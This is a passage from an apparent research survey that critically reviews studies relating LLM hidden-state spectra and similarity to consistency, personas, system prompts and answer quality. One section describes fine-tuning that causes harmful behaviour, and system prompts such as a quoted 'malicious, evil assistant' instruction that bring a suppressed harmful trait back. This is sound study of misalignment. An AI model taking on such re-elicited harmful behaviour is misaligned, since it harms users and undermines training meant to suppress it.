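The hidden states contained information that the text classifier did not capture. But their advantage over entropy, which needs only the model's output probabilities, was 0.033 (95% interval −0.074 to 0.141). The probe for correctness did as well as the one for sensitivity, so both may partly detect difficult problems. After the researchers removed what the correctness probe could explain, the sensitivity probe still scored 0.738. Agreement among repeated answers to one version predicted sensitivity barely better than chance, which suggests that stability under sampling is a poor guide to this kind of sensitivity.

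The 0.760 is probably somewhat too high, because it comes from the best of 28 layers and 71% of the families left out for testing had relatives built on a similar template in the training data. When the researchers left out an entire field, such as mechanics, the probe scored 0.750, but they report an average of 0.734 with shuffled labels, which should give about 0.5. Either the procedure inflates the scores or the 0.734 is a mistake, which is possible because the paper also lists it as the probe's own score in this test.

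### A trained probe compared with a measure of spread

The main probe averages the four hidden states, which removes the differences between them, so it does not measure spread. A probe that used only one version did nearly as well, at 0.747. The probe's errors suggest that it recognises types of problem. It gave one Ohm's law family a 97% chance of being sensitive, although the measured drop was zero. The problem resembled sensitive ones but had no distracting number close to the answer, and such numbers produced the largest drops.

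Mishra and colleagues also trained a probe on the variance of the hidden states across the four versions. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a larger model trained for reasoning, the probe reached 0.703 at the best of 64 layers, with a 95% interval from 0.602 to 0.797. This comes closer to testing whether stable hidden states go with stable behaviour, but a trained classifier can learn which parts of the variance matter, while a spectral measure applies the same formula to every family.

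Suppose two coordinates vary independently, and only the second affects the answer. Their variances are 4 and 1 in one family, and 1 and 4 in another. The two families have the same spectrum, but a trained probe can learn to give the second coordinate more weight.

The same kind of probe had an AUROC of 0.702 in Llama, almost the same as in DeepSeek, but its best layer was layer 0, before any processing. The researchers attribute this result to the words of the prompts and make no claim about Llama's internal processing. An AUROC of about 0.70 is therefore weak evidence that a model's later layers represent instability. None of the listed predictors is an untrained measure of spread, such as the total variance or effective rank of the four states. Effective rank would also have a narrow range, because four centred points span at most three directions.

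There may not be a general direction for sensitivity either. A probe trained on irrelevant quantities scored 0.451 on distractors in the answer's units, and one trained on those distractors scored 0.511 on irrelevant quantities. In Qwen, much of the behaviour instead depended on a single attention head, one of the parallel units that perform the attention step. Removing head 11 in layer 16 more than reversed the average drop in 20 families chosen for their strong sensitivity, while random changes of equal size reduced it by 2%. The researchers found no reliable effect with the same method in the other two models. Where the effect holds, a small part of the network determines how much an irrelevant number matters, and its influence need not dominate the spectrum.

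### Spectral coverage of the examples in a prompt

A prompt can also contain worked examples of a task, from which the model infers how to answer a new question. Researchers call this in-context learning and the examples demonstrations. The answer should not depend much on which suitable demonstrations one happens to choose. Wang and Xia (2026), in *Stability of In-Context Learning*, define stability by drawing two independent sets of $K$ demonstrations for the same question and comparing the resulting output distributions $p$ and $p'$:

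$$\Pr\left(d(p, p') \le \tau\right) \ge 1 - \xi.$$

Here $d$ measures how far apart the distributions are, $\tau$ is the largest acceptable difference and $\xi$ is the permitted rate of failure. Checking this directly takes many runs of the model, so Wang and Xia look for a condition that one can compute from the demonstrations alone. They use a separate sentence encoder to turn each demonstration's input into a vector, and stack the vectors as the rows of $\mathbf{H}$. Their second-moment matrix is

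$$\hat{\boldsymbol{\Sigma}} = \frac{1}{K}\mathbf{H}^{\top}\mathbf{H}.$$

This is an uncentred covariance matrix. Spectral coverage is good when its smallest eigenvalue plus a small constant $\rho$ is at least a chosen floor $\delta$. The rows are not hidden states of the model that answers the question, because those are not available for the commercial models in the experiments.

The smallest eigenvalue matters because Wang and Xia treat the model as if it fitted a ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights, to the demonstrations. With $\mathbf{y}$ as the demonstrations' labels, the fitted weights are

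$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = (\hat{\boldsymbol{\Sigma}} + \rho\mathbf{I})^{-1}\,\frac{1}{K}\mathbf{H}^{\top}\mathbf{y}.$$

The inverse divides each component of $\mathbf{H}^{\top}\mathbf{y}/K$ by the eigenvalue in that direction. If the eigenvalues, including $\rho$, are 1 and 0.01, and new labels shift both components by 0.01, the weights move by 0.01 in the first direction and by 1 in the second. When the demonstrations barely cover a direction, a small change in the data can therefore cause a large change in the prediction.

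In this account, a more evenly spread spectrum goes with greater stability, because for a given total energy the smallest eigenvalue is largest when the spectrum is flat. This is consistent with the idea that rewordings of one question should have similar hidden states, because the rows here represent different examples, which should cover the range of the task.

#### What the theory guarantees

Let $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ be the second-moment matrix for all possible demonstrations and $\|\boldsymbol{\Sigma}\|$ its largest eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue reaches the floor with probability at least $1 - \xi$ if

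$$K \ge C\,\frac{\|\boldsymbol{\Sigma}\|^2}{\Delta^2}\; r \,\ln\frac{c\,r}{\xi}, \qquad r = \frac{\operatorname{tr}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}}{\|\boldsymbol{\Sigma}\|}.$$

Here $C$ and $c$ are constants, and the margin $\Delta$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ plus $\rho$ minus $\delta$. The quantity $r$ is the stable rank, although the paper calls it the effective rank. More varied demonstrations thus require a larger $K$. The result assumes that the demonstrations are independent, that the margin is positive and that extreme vectors are about as rare as under a normal distribution.

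This guarantee covers the encoder's vectors, not the model's answers. To get from one to the other, one has to assume that the model behaves like a ridge regression on those vectors and that its output changes smoothly with the fitted weights. Even then, the main bound on the difference between two sets of weights is loose:

$$\|\hat{\mathbf{w}} - \hat{\mathbf{w}}'\| \le \frac{2B}{\delta} + \frac{B}{\delta^2}\,\|\hat{\boldsymbol{\Sigma}} - \hat{\boldsymbol{\Sigma}}'\|,$$

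where $B$ limits the size of the labels. As $K$ grows, the second term shrinks but the first does not, so the inequality cannot show that the difference becomes small. Another result in the paper does give a variance that shrinks with $K$, but there the inputs stay fixed and only random errors in the labels vary. It does not cover the choice of different demonstrations.

#### Comparison with observed stability

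Most of the experiments compare the predicted $K$ with the number of demonstrations at which accuracy levels off. Across six commercial models and six datasets, the prediction was 1.3 to 2.5 times that number. After calibration on the plateaus of other tasks, it was 1.02 to 1.20 times that number. Wang and Xia acknowledge that a plateau in accuracy is not the same as stability.

They also measured stability directly on three tasks, using 200 questions per task and 50 pairs of demonstration sets per question. On multiple-choice reasoning, 63% of pairs met the stricter tolerance with eight demonstrations, 91% with 16 and 96% with 24. The predicted $K$ exactly matched the number of demonstrations needed for 90% stability in all six combinations of task and tolerance.

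There are several reasons to doubt that match. The paper reports that accuracy on multiple-choice reasoning levels off at 16 demonstrations under one tolerance and 8 under the other, although accuracy does not depend on the tolerance. Two of the three encoders produce vectors with 384 coordinates, so with 16 demonstrations at least 368 eigenvalues are zero before $\rho$ is added. The condition on the smallest eigenvalue therefore cannot hold at the predicted values of 8 to 32 unless one first reduces the number of dimensions. The paper also reports that raising the floor from 10% to 90% of the smallest eigenvalue lowered the predicted $K$ from 95 to 25, but its formula implies an 81-fold increase.

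The smallest eigenvalue is also sensitive to small numerical changes. Without $\rho$, adding random noise of 0.1% of the average eigenvalue made the standard deviation of the predicted $K$ almost as large as its mean. Including $\rho$ reduced the standard deviation to 19% of the mean.

Adding demonstrations tends to improve both coverage and stability, so the two can rise together even if coverage itself does not affect stability. A stronger test would compare demonstration sets of the same size but different coverage.

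### Correct decisions with different hidden states

Zhao, Han and Hovy (2026), in *When Correct Decisions Hide Internal Stress*, looked for changes in models' hidden states when their decisions stay correct. They gave five models an image with two captions and asked which caption fitted better. One caption was correct, and the other changed an object, an attribute, a relation or the order of words. They showed each pair in both orders and kept the pairs where the model chose correctly both times, which were 79% to 85% of 11,522 pairs, depending on the model.

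For each remaining case, the study gave the model a false caption and measured the cosine distance between the hidden state just before the answer and a reference state for the same image with a correct caption. It compared this with the distance for a caption that was also correct but worded differently. False captions moved the hidden state further than rewording did in all five models. The table gives the average extra distance, along with summary scores for compression and separability.

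| Model | Correct in both orders | Excess distance | Compression | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3VL 2B | 83.8% | 0.019 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3VL 4B | 80.1% | 0.068 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3VL 8B | 83.9% | 0.129 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemma3 4B | 78.7% | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| InternVL3 2B | 84.9% | 0.038 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Zhao and colleagues accept that a larger distance may mean a clearer distinction, so the excess distance is not necessarily a sign of instability. The model has a reason to choose one caption over the other only when one is false, and one would expect the hidden state just before the answer to reflect this. Controlling for word overlap and for how strongly the model preferred its answer reduced the excess in InternVL3 from 0.038 to 0.011, but slightly increased it in Qwen3VL 8B. Zhao and colleagues also measured the distance at one layer per model, which they chose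 because it responded strongly to the false captions.

The study uses spectral measures in its compression score, which draws on effective rank, participation ratio, the variance in the leading direction and how closely the hidden states point in the same direction. The separability score reflects how much the main directions of variation differ between false captions and controls. Both scores are scaled so that the lowest of the five models gets 0 and the highest gets 1, which may exaggerate small differences.

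Qwen3VL 2B and InternVL3 are at opposite ends of the compression scale, but their rates of correct decisions differ by only about one percentage point. Qwen3VL 8B has the largest excess distance but the lowest separability. Five models are too few to establish a correlation, and selecting only correct cases prevents a test within each model. The excluded cases, between 15% and 21% of the total, include those where reversing the captions changed the model's choice. Comparing the spectra of those cases with those of an equal number of stable cases would test the connection between compression and consistency more directly.

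## System prompts and personas

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before the user's messages, for example to give the model a persona or rules to follow. The model can attend to these instructions when it processes every later token. If they reorganise the hidden states, they might also make the model behave the same way each time.

Behavioural tests show that personas do not reliably make models consistent. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models filled in an ADHD questionnaire over 50 runs while playing personas of different intensities. The persona accounted for about 92% of the variation in scores, so it largely set the average, but scores varied more when the persona was moderate. *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (2023) found that adding any persona, even "You are a normal person", made models less consistent on average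 when they rated a statement and its negation. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports that multiple-choice answers given under a persona were unstable when the prompt's wording or the temperature changed. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) cites work by Han and colleagues in which models given the same personality prompt expressed it differently in four conversational settings.

### How many layers a system prompt changes

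In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured how system prompts change the hidden states of 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They combined 20 short system prompts, four in each of five categories, with 100 user queries.

For each query and layer, they centre the hidden states of the input tokens with and without the system prompt. The perturbation matrix is the difference,

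$$\mathbf{E} = \bar{\mathbf{Y}} - \bar{\mathbf{X}},$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{Y}}$ is the centred matrix with the system prompt and $\bar{\mathbf{X}}$ the one without it. Subtraction requires matching rows, so both matrices presumably contain only the query's tokens, because the system prompt's own tokens have no counterpart in the other run.

They then compare the two matrices using centred kernel alignment (CKA). This is the cosine similarity between their Gram matrices, $K = \bar{\mathbf{X}}\bar{\mathbf{X}}^{\top}$ and $K' = \bar{\mathbf{Y}}\bar{\mathbf{Y}}^{\top}$, treated as long lists of numbers:

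$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}\,K'_{ij}}{\|K\|_F\,\|K'\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A layer counts as changed if this similarity, averaged over the queries, is below 0.95. Penetration depth is the share of layers that change. A prompt that changes 8 of 32 layers has a penetration depth of 25%, whether those layers are at the start, in the middle or at the end.

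Usama and Chang justify the 0.95 threshold on the grounds that similarity under identical prompts averaged 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003. By these figures, the threshold is about 16 standard deviations below the average, not about 300 as they report. The exact threshold matters little, since the models ranked in nearly the same order at thresholds from 0.90 to 0.99.

The table shows the average penetration depth for each category in the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

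| Category | Example | Penetration depth |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a grumpy old man who hates technology." | 50.3% |
| Format | "Limit all responses to exactly 3 sentences." | 44.5% |
| Subject area | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety." | 7.3% |
| Minimal | "You are an AI." | 4.9% |

The physics professor and the grumpy old man are both characters, so the category averages may depend more on the style an instruction demands than on whether it names a character. This may also explain why, among the persona prompts, the one for a Shakespearean actor who must answer in iambic pentameter changed 61% of layers, while the one for a kindergarten teacher who explains everything simply changed 36%.

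Centring removes any change that adds the same vector to every hidden state. Suppose two tokens have the hidden states (1, 0) and (3, 0) without the system prompt, and (1, 5) and (3, 5) with it. The centred matrices are identical, so $\mathbf{E}$ is zero and the similarity is 1. But Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that adding one vector to a set of hidden states can change what a model does, so the low value for safety prompts does not show that these prompts have no effect. Usama and Chang trained classifiers that identified a prompt's category from the change in hidden states with 97.8% average accuracy, including in layers where the similarity was close to 1.

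The similarity also measures how much the hidden states change, but not in which direction. Restrictive safety prompts and the instruction "You have no restrictions" had almost the same profile across layers, with an average correlation of 0.997. Usama and Chang conclude that both use the same pathways, but two instructions that push hidden states in opposite directions could produce the same profile.

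A change in many layers can start in a small part of the model. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that three attention heads in a single layer control persona style in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Later layers receive whatever those heads add, so many layers could count as changed.

### Effective rank and the size of the change

Usama and Chang also computed the effective rank of $\mathbf{E}$, using unsquared singular values. Within each of the 14 smaller models, prompts whose perturbation had a lower effective rank tended to change more layers, with rank correlations of −0.59 to −0.79. This negative correlation is consistent with the idea that a concentrated perturbation reorganises the model more thoroughly.

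But larger perturbations also changed more layers. The Frobenius norm of $\mathbf{E}$ in the middle layer correlated with penetration depth at 0.71 to 0.95. After the researchers controlled for this norm, the correlation between effective rank and penetration depth shrank to between 0.11 and 0.25 and was no longer significant. In the example they plot, that correlation went from −0.79 to 0.17.

The formula for a partial correlation shows how this can happen. With $x$ for effective rank, $y$ for depth and $z$ for size,

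$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

Suppose size correlates with depth at 0.95 and with effective rank at −0.86. The product of these correlations is −0.82, which accounts for all of the observed −0.79, and the partial correlation formula gives 0.17. With about 20 prompts per model, the 95% interval around 0.17 is roughly −0.3 to 0.6. The data give no evidence that concentration matters once size is known, but they do not rule out a moderate effect.

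Size has an advantage as a predictor because it and depth both come from comparing the same hidden states. Usama and Chang prove that

$$1 - \mathrm{CKA} \;\le\; 2\,\|\mathbf{E}\|_F^2 \,/\, \|K\|_F + \text{higher-order terms},$$

so a small perturbation cannot lower the similarity much. The bound does not guarantee that a large one will. If the system prompt doubled every hidden state, $\mathbf{E}$ would be as large as $\bar{\mathbf{X}}$ itself and the similarity would still be 1.

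Usama and Chang had a theoretical reason to expect concentration to have an effect. A layer treated as linear amplifies some directions more than others, and a perturbation concentrated along the most amplified direction grows fastest. But a perturbation concentrated along a weakly amplified direction would hardly grow, so the argument depends on the perturbation's direction as well as its spectrum. Usama and Chang suggest that size and concentration may be too entangled in real prompts to separate, and propose experiments with artificial perturbations.

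The spectrum of $\mathbf{E}$ also differs from the spectrum of the hidden states. A perturbation along the hidden states' leading direction can increase or decrease their spread in that direction. Reversing the perturbation's sign switches between these two effects but leaves the singular values of $\mathbf{E}$ the same. So even a firm link between the effective rank of $\mathbf{E}$ and depth would not show that a system prompt makes the hidden states more concentrated.

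### Output change is not consistency

To measure behaviour, Usama and Chang generated one answer per query and system prompt with greedy decoding. They compared the answers under different system prompts using ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. Output change is one minus the average ROUGE-L similarity over all pairs of prompts. Across the 17 models, output change had a rank correlation of 0.761 with penetration depth.

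This measures how strongly a model responds to different instructions. A model that follows every instruction and gives identical output whenever the prompt is the same would have a large output change and perfect consistency. Testing consistency would require repeated samples under one system prompt, or several wordings of the same instruction. The minimal prompts come closest to this, since "You are a helpful assistant" and "You are an AI" ask for almost the same thing, but the reported correlation also includes the Shakespearean actor and bullet-point prompts.

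The correlation is also across models, whereas the effective-rank analysis compared prompts within one model. The two results cannot be combined to link concentration to output through depth, because models differ in architecture and training as well as depth.

Some of the statistics are unclear. The correlation was 0.645 (p = 0.032) without the format prompts, which change the wording of answers mechanically. That p-value fits 11 models, rather than the 14 in the core set. The overall penetration depths of all 14 smaller models also correspond to whole numbers of layers, which suggests the researchers averaged the similarity over prompts before counting layers, although they describe computing the depth for each prompt and then averaging.

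An intervention gives some evidence that the changed layers affect the output. The researchers ran a model with a system prompt, but replaced the hidden states in the five most changed layers with those from a run without it. On ten programming tasks, this altered the share of output lines that looked like code. In 16 of 17 models, the effect was larger than when they replaced the states in the five least changed layers. But the replacement states in those layers were almost the same as the originals, so replacing them should have little effect anyway. A control that altered other layers by an equal amount would be more informative.

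### Persona intensity and cached keys and values

*Persona Intensity Produces a Dose-Response Shift in KV-Cache Spectral Shape*, an unreviewed paper from Glitchlit Systems and Liberation Labs, relates personas to a spectrum more directly. It measures the spectra of matrices of cached keys and values, which are vectors that a model computes from each token's hidden state and stores so that later tokens can attend to them. The experiments tested Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with system prompts at five levels of intensity, from a neutral instruction to the full voice of a character.

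The researchers first applied a standard correction for length, fitting a straight line to each spectral feature against length and keeping the residuals. Nine of 16 comparisons between persona levels remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The largest difference was 2.83 standard deviations.

They then fitted a separate slope for each group. Every comparison fell to chance, with AUROCs below 0.55, and they attributed all the apparent effects to the features changing differently with length in different groups.

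A persona effect can disappear when the length correction fits a separate slope for each prompt. Whether that makes the effect artificial depends on the question. Suppose a feature grows by 0.01 per token under a neutral prompt and by 0.02 per token under a persona. At 200 tokens it is 2 under the neutral prompt and 4 under the persona. A correction with a single slope leaves this difference in place, while separate slopes remove it because both lines start at zero. The persona still doubles the feature at every length, but it would be a mistake to describe this as a fixed persona signature that remains after accounting for length.

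In the third stage, the researchers found that they had extracted features differently in two arms of the experiment, which had produced a false result about how specific the effect was. They corrected the error and compared the averages of the five levels. The kurtosis of the singular values, calculated on the difference between features from the generated answer and features from the prompt, rose with persona intensity, with a rank correlation of 0.672.

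Kurtosis measures how much of the variation among a set of numbers comes from extreme values, but it is a poor substitute for concentration. If one singular value is 10 and the other 99 are 1, the kurtosis is 98 and the top share is 0.50. Reducing the large value to 2 leaves the kurtosis at 98 but lowers the top share to 0.04.

The researchers consider the surviving effect separate from answer length. But comparing averages does not by itself adjust for length, and longer answers can add singular values, so the finding needs to be replicated with answers of equal length. The abstract reports no test of whether stronger personas made the models more consistent.

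### Different wordings of one identity

If an identity is stable, rewording its description should make little difference. *Identity as Attractor* (Vasilenko, 2026) tested this inside Llama 3.1 8B, using a 609-word Russian document that describes an agent called YAR. The test also used seven paraphrases of the document and seven documents of similar length and format about other agents, such as a legal advisor and a fitness coach.

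Vasilenko averaged the hidden states of all tokens in each document at layers 8, 16 and 24, and compared the averages using cosine distance, which measures similarity rather than a spectrum. At layer 24, the average distance was 0.0070 among versions of the YAR document and 0.0221 between those versions and the other agents' documents. Every pair of YAR versions was closer together than any pair of documents about different agents. Gemma 2 9B showed a similar separation. The smallest p-values, below $10^{-27}$, overstate the evidence because each document appears in many pairs.

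Several further tests narrowed down the cause:

- Giving the other agents the same command format as YAR changed the distances by less than 0.001.
- Copying YAR's section headings and command vocabulary as well left the distance at 0.0182 in layer 24 of Llama, so format explains only a small part of the gap.
- The separation disappeared when Vasilenko used the last token's hidden state instead of the average. At layer 8 the distances were 0.234 and 0.238.
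- Paraphrases of a financial analyst's description also clustered, with an average distance of 0.0084 at layer 24. Clustering is therefore a general property of paraphrases, as Vasilenko acknowledges.

The YAR versions were slightly closer together than the analyst's, but the YAR document was about four times as long. Text length affects these averages because they include the first token. If that token's hidden state has 1,000 times the norm of the others, it contributes 0.6 times an ordinary state's norm to an average over the YAR document's 1,631 tokens, and about four times an ordinary state's norm to an average over an 88-word text of about 240 tokens. This could explain much of why a five-sentence summary of YAR was about ten times as far from the full versions as they were from one another. Length alone would not explain why random 88-word excerpts were even further away than the summary.

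The behavioural evidence comes from a small trial in which Vasilenko asked Llama five questions, such as how it makes decisions, and scored each answer from 0 to 5 for signs of the agent's character. The average was 1.4 without the document and 2.0 with it. Without the document, adding a vector that pointed from the other agents' hidden states towards YAR's raised the average to 1.8 at the best strength. At the highest strength, the output became incoherent and the average fell to 0.4. The gain from 1.4 to 1.8 is two points in total across the five answers, which equals the gain on a single criterion, whether the model spoke as if it remembered earlier conversations.

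None of this measures behavioural consistency. The natural test would be to use each of the seven paraphrases as a system prompt, ask the same questions and compare the answers. Like Castillo and colleagues' study of identity prompts, the experiment shows that an identity leaves a recognisable trace in the hidden states, but it doesn't show that the identity determines behaviour.

### Directions for personality traits

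In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) looked for a link between internal geometry and how strongly models exaggerate human personality patterns. They used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to questionnaires on 16 traits and feelings, including empathy, loneliness and extraversion. A model received one student's answers to one questionnaire and predicted that student's answers to the others.

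Some of these traits are correlated in people. If two traits have a correlation of 0.3 among the students and 0.45 in the model's predictions, the model has amplified the relationship by a factor of 1.5. The researchers estimated this factor over all pairs of traits as the slope of a regression line. Across the 14 models, the slope ranged from about 0.5 in the smallest model to 1.5 in Qwen2.5 14B Instruct.

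They derived a direction for each trait by subtracting the average hidden state under a low-scoring profile from the average under a high-scoring one. They then correlated the cosines between the 16 directions with the corresponding correlations among the students. This correlation was 0.66 for Qwen2.5 14B Instruct but at most 0.14 for the base models, which have no instruction tuning.

Models whose geometry matched the human pattern more closely also amplified it more. The correlation was 0.68 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.87) and hardly changed after controlling for model size. It was 0.90 among the seven instruction-tuned models and 0.17 among the seven base models, although the difference was not significant (p = 0.064). Qwen2.5 14B Base amplified the pattern with a slope of 1.28 despite having almost no matching geometry, so amplification does not require a match. Hsu and colleagues wrote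 in an earlier conference abstract that geometry predicts amplification, but in the full paper they describe an association and make no causal claim.

To test the match for significance, the researchers shuffled the trait labels 10,000 times. Shuffling the labels of a cosine matrix leaves its eigenvalues unchanged, so every shuffled version had the same spectrum as the original. The result therefore depended on which traits had similar directions, which can't be determined from the spectrum.

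Amplification also does not imply consistency, because a model could exaggerate the link between loneliness and low life satisfaction and still answer differently when someone rewords the questionnaire. The researchers took the most probable answer to each item and did not sample again.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to predict which of two tasks a model would choose. They found a direction that tracked preferences as the prompt changed and was largely shared across personas, even those with very different preferences. Moving the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B along this direction changed its choices.

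### When a trained trait returns

The strongest link between hidden states and sampled behaviour comes from a study of traits that training was supposed to suppress. Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful material, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example. The model then tends to behave normally without the instruction, but other system prompts can bring back the bad behaviour.

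In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tested 18 system prompts on versions of Qwen2.5 7B and 14B trained on five harmful datasets. They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and recorded how often the harmful trait appeared. On separate questions, they measured the cosine similarity between the hidden state just before the answer and the average state from the inoculated training examples. They also tested 20 prompts on models that had learned to write in capital letters, sampling one answer to each of 400 questions.

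The baseline was the similarity between each system prompt and the training instruction, as measured by a separate text-embedding model. The table gives rank correlations with how often the trait returned.

| Trait and model | Hidden-state similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Harmful behaviour, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
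| Capital letters, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The hidden states capture something that the text comparison misses. Part of the advantage may come from the choice of layer, since Kwon and colleagues used the layer with the highest correlation and the text measure had no comparable choice. The prompts also included the training instruction, which should score high on both similarity and behaviour. The study is correlational and did not test whether altering the hidden states changes the trait.

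A trait can become more common while behaviour becomes less consistent. The 7B models gave harmful answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the malicious one. If a trait appears at rate $p$, the probability that two randomly drawn answers both show it or both lack it is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. That probability is 98% with the empty prompt and 50%, the lowest possible value, with the malicious one. Some of the inconsistency could come from differences between questions or between the five fine-tuned models. Even so, the system prompt that should bring the hidden state closest to the training context produced much less uniform behaviour than the empty one.

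### Spectra compared with directions and similarity

The studies measure different outcomes, so their correlations do not form a single ranking.

| Study | Internal measure | Type | Related to | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usama and Chang | Effective rank of the perturbation | Spectrum | Share of layers changed | −0.59 to −0.79; 0.11 to 0.25 after controlling for size |
| *Persona Intensity Produces a Dose-Response Shift in KV-Cache Spectral Shape* | Kurtosis of singular values | Spectrum | Intensity of the instruction | 0.67 |
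| Usama and Chang | Share of layers changed | Similarity | Output change across models | 0.76 |
| Hsu and colleagues | Cosines between trait directions | Directions | Amplification across models | 0.68 |
| Kwon and colleagues | Cosine with the training context | Similarity | How often a trait appears | 0.77 to 0.92 |

One spectral measure predicted another internal measurement, and the other varied with the instruction, but neither was used to predict behaviour. The correlations with behaviour all involve directions or similarity.

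Similarity to the training context has an advantage in predicting which trait appears, because it compares each prompt with a reference chosen for its connection to the trait. Effective rank uses no reference, so two system prompts that elicit opposite traits could have the same effective rank. A measure without a reference might still predict consistency, which does not depend on which trait appears.

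Kwon and colleagues' design could test this with little change. For each system prompt, one could stack the hidden states from the separate questions, calculate their top share and average cosine, and compare both with the agreement among the 50 sampled answers to each test question.

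## Answer quality, correctness and training

Most studies that relate spectra to a model's output measure whether the answers are good, not whether they agree with each other. These studies are still relevant to consistency, because consistency and correctness often occur together. A spectral measure may also predict well because it correlates with something simpler, such as text length, question difficulty or model size.

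### Stable rank and preferred answers

Tang and Yang (2025) propose in *SR-GRPO* that better answers have hidden states that spread over more directions. They run a prompt and a finished answer through a model, stack the last layer's hidden states into a matrix and calculate its stable rank without centring. Their descriptions differ on whether the prompt's tokens are included, but the main test uses only the response's.

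That test uses RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses. The two responses in each pair answer the same prompt, and one is preferred. The researchers predicted that the response with the higher stable rank would be the preferred one, and compared this rule with three ways of asking the model. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for each method.

| Model | Stable rank | Yes-or-no judgement | Score from 1 to 5 | Direct comparison |
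|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 67.0 | 65.6 | 38.8 | 47.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 58.1 | 56.4 | 56.7 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 70.9 | 66.3 | 42.4 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 76.0 | 65.9 | 37.2 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.0 | 78.0 | 83.7 | 72.0 |

Two of the baselines are set up in ways that favour stable rank. In the direct comparison, a model was counted as correct only if it chose the preferred response in both orders, so random guessing would score 25% rather than 50%. Scores from 1 to 5 often tie, which probably explains why some models did worse than chance on that baseline. The yes-or-no judgement is the fairest baseline, and stable rank beat it by 1 to 10 percentage points.

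Stable rank predicted preferences at about chance level in layers 5 to 25, and its accuracy rose only near the end of the network. Massive activations in the first token could explain this. If the matrix included that token's hidden state, the stable rank would stay close to 1 in the middle layers regardless of the answer's content.

Length may explain the predictions. Across all responses, stable rank had a rank correlation of −0.29 with the number of tokens and −0.37 with the number of sentences, so shorter answers tended to score higher. Stable rank also rises with the share of distinct words and with how poorly a text compresses. Tang and Yang infer from this that stable rank is higher for text dense in information, but both measures also tend to be higher in short texts. Tang and Yang do not report how often the shorter response was the preferred one.

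When the researchers cut each prompt and response to 512 tokens, accuracy hardly changed, but three quarters of the texts were already shorter than that. Cutting them to 128 tokens lowered overall accuracy from 84% to 63%, and accuracy on code from 88% to 25%. The researchers attribute the drop on code to lost program logic, but losing information should lower accuracy only to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Either the relationship reversed, or many pairs became identical once cut and were counted as errors.

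Other spectral measures did much worse on the same pairs. Effective rank, computed from unsquared singular values, was higher for the preferred answer in 54.5% of all pairs and only 12.8% of mathematics pairs. On mathematics, therefore, the preferred solution usually had a higher stable rank but a lower effective rank than the rejected one. This could happen if the rejected solutions were longer. In the earlier example where every pair of tokens has a cosine of 0.5, going from 10 tokens to 1,000 raises the stable rank only from 1.8 to 2.0, but raises this version of effective rank from 9 to 927. The finding is specific to stable rank and does not support a general claim that good answers have high dimensionality.

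### Spread in answers and concentration in prompts

Tang and Yang's result and the idea that concentrated hidden states indicate a coherent prompt could both be true, though they seem to conflict. Tang and Yang's result concerns a matrix with a row for each token of an answer, not each token of a prompt. A prompt that keeps to a single question can have tokens with similar hidden states, while a good answer to it introduces new quantities, steps and reasons.

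The measures also differ, so one answer can look more concentrated than another by the top-singular-value ratio but more spread out by stable rank. This happens when the ratio rises while the top share falls, as in the ten-token example, because a lower top share means a higher stable rank.

In Tang and Yang's data, spread-out tokens can also go with a steady topic. They used a separate encoder to turn each sentence of a response into a vector. Responses with a higher stable rank tended to have sentence vectors that were closer together (a rank correlation of −0.25 between stable rank and average distance) and sentences whose relevance to the prompt varied less (0.32 with a score for steady relevance). These correlations may partly reflect response length, but they count against the assumption that spread among tokens means a wandering text.

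A bad answer can have low stable rank because it repeats itself. In one of their examples, a response about image files got stuck repeating "Image >" and had a low stable rank. The top-singular-value ratio would tend to be high for such text, as it is for one repeated token. As with prompts, quality may be highest somewhere between repetition and a jumble of unrelated words. If so, in a set of answers with many repetitive failures, better answers would tend to have greater spread. This doesn't confirm the claim about prompts, which still needs to be tested separately.

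### Stable rank as a training reward

Tang and Yang sampled 16 answers to each question in five science and mathematics tests and kept the one with the highest stable rank. In four small models, average accuracy was about 3 to 6 percentage points higher than with greedy decoding. The abstract gives an average gain of 11.3 percentage points, which does not match the detailed results. Tang and Yang compared their choice with a random one, but not with the most common answer or the shortest.

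They also used stable rank as the only reward in reinforcement learning. Their method builds on GRPO, which samples several answers to a prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. A frozen copy of the original model computes the stable rank, so the model in training cannot raise its reward by changing how it represents the same text. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests after training with different rewards.

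| Reward | Qwen2.5 1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28.0 | 58.5 |
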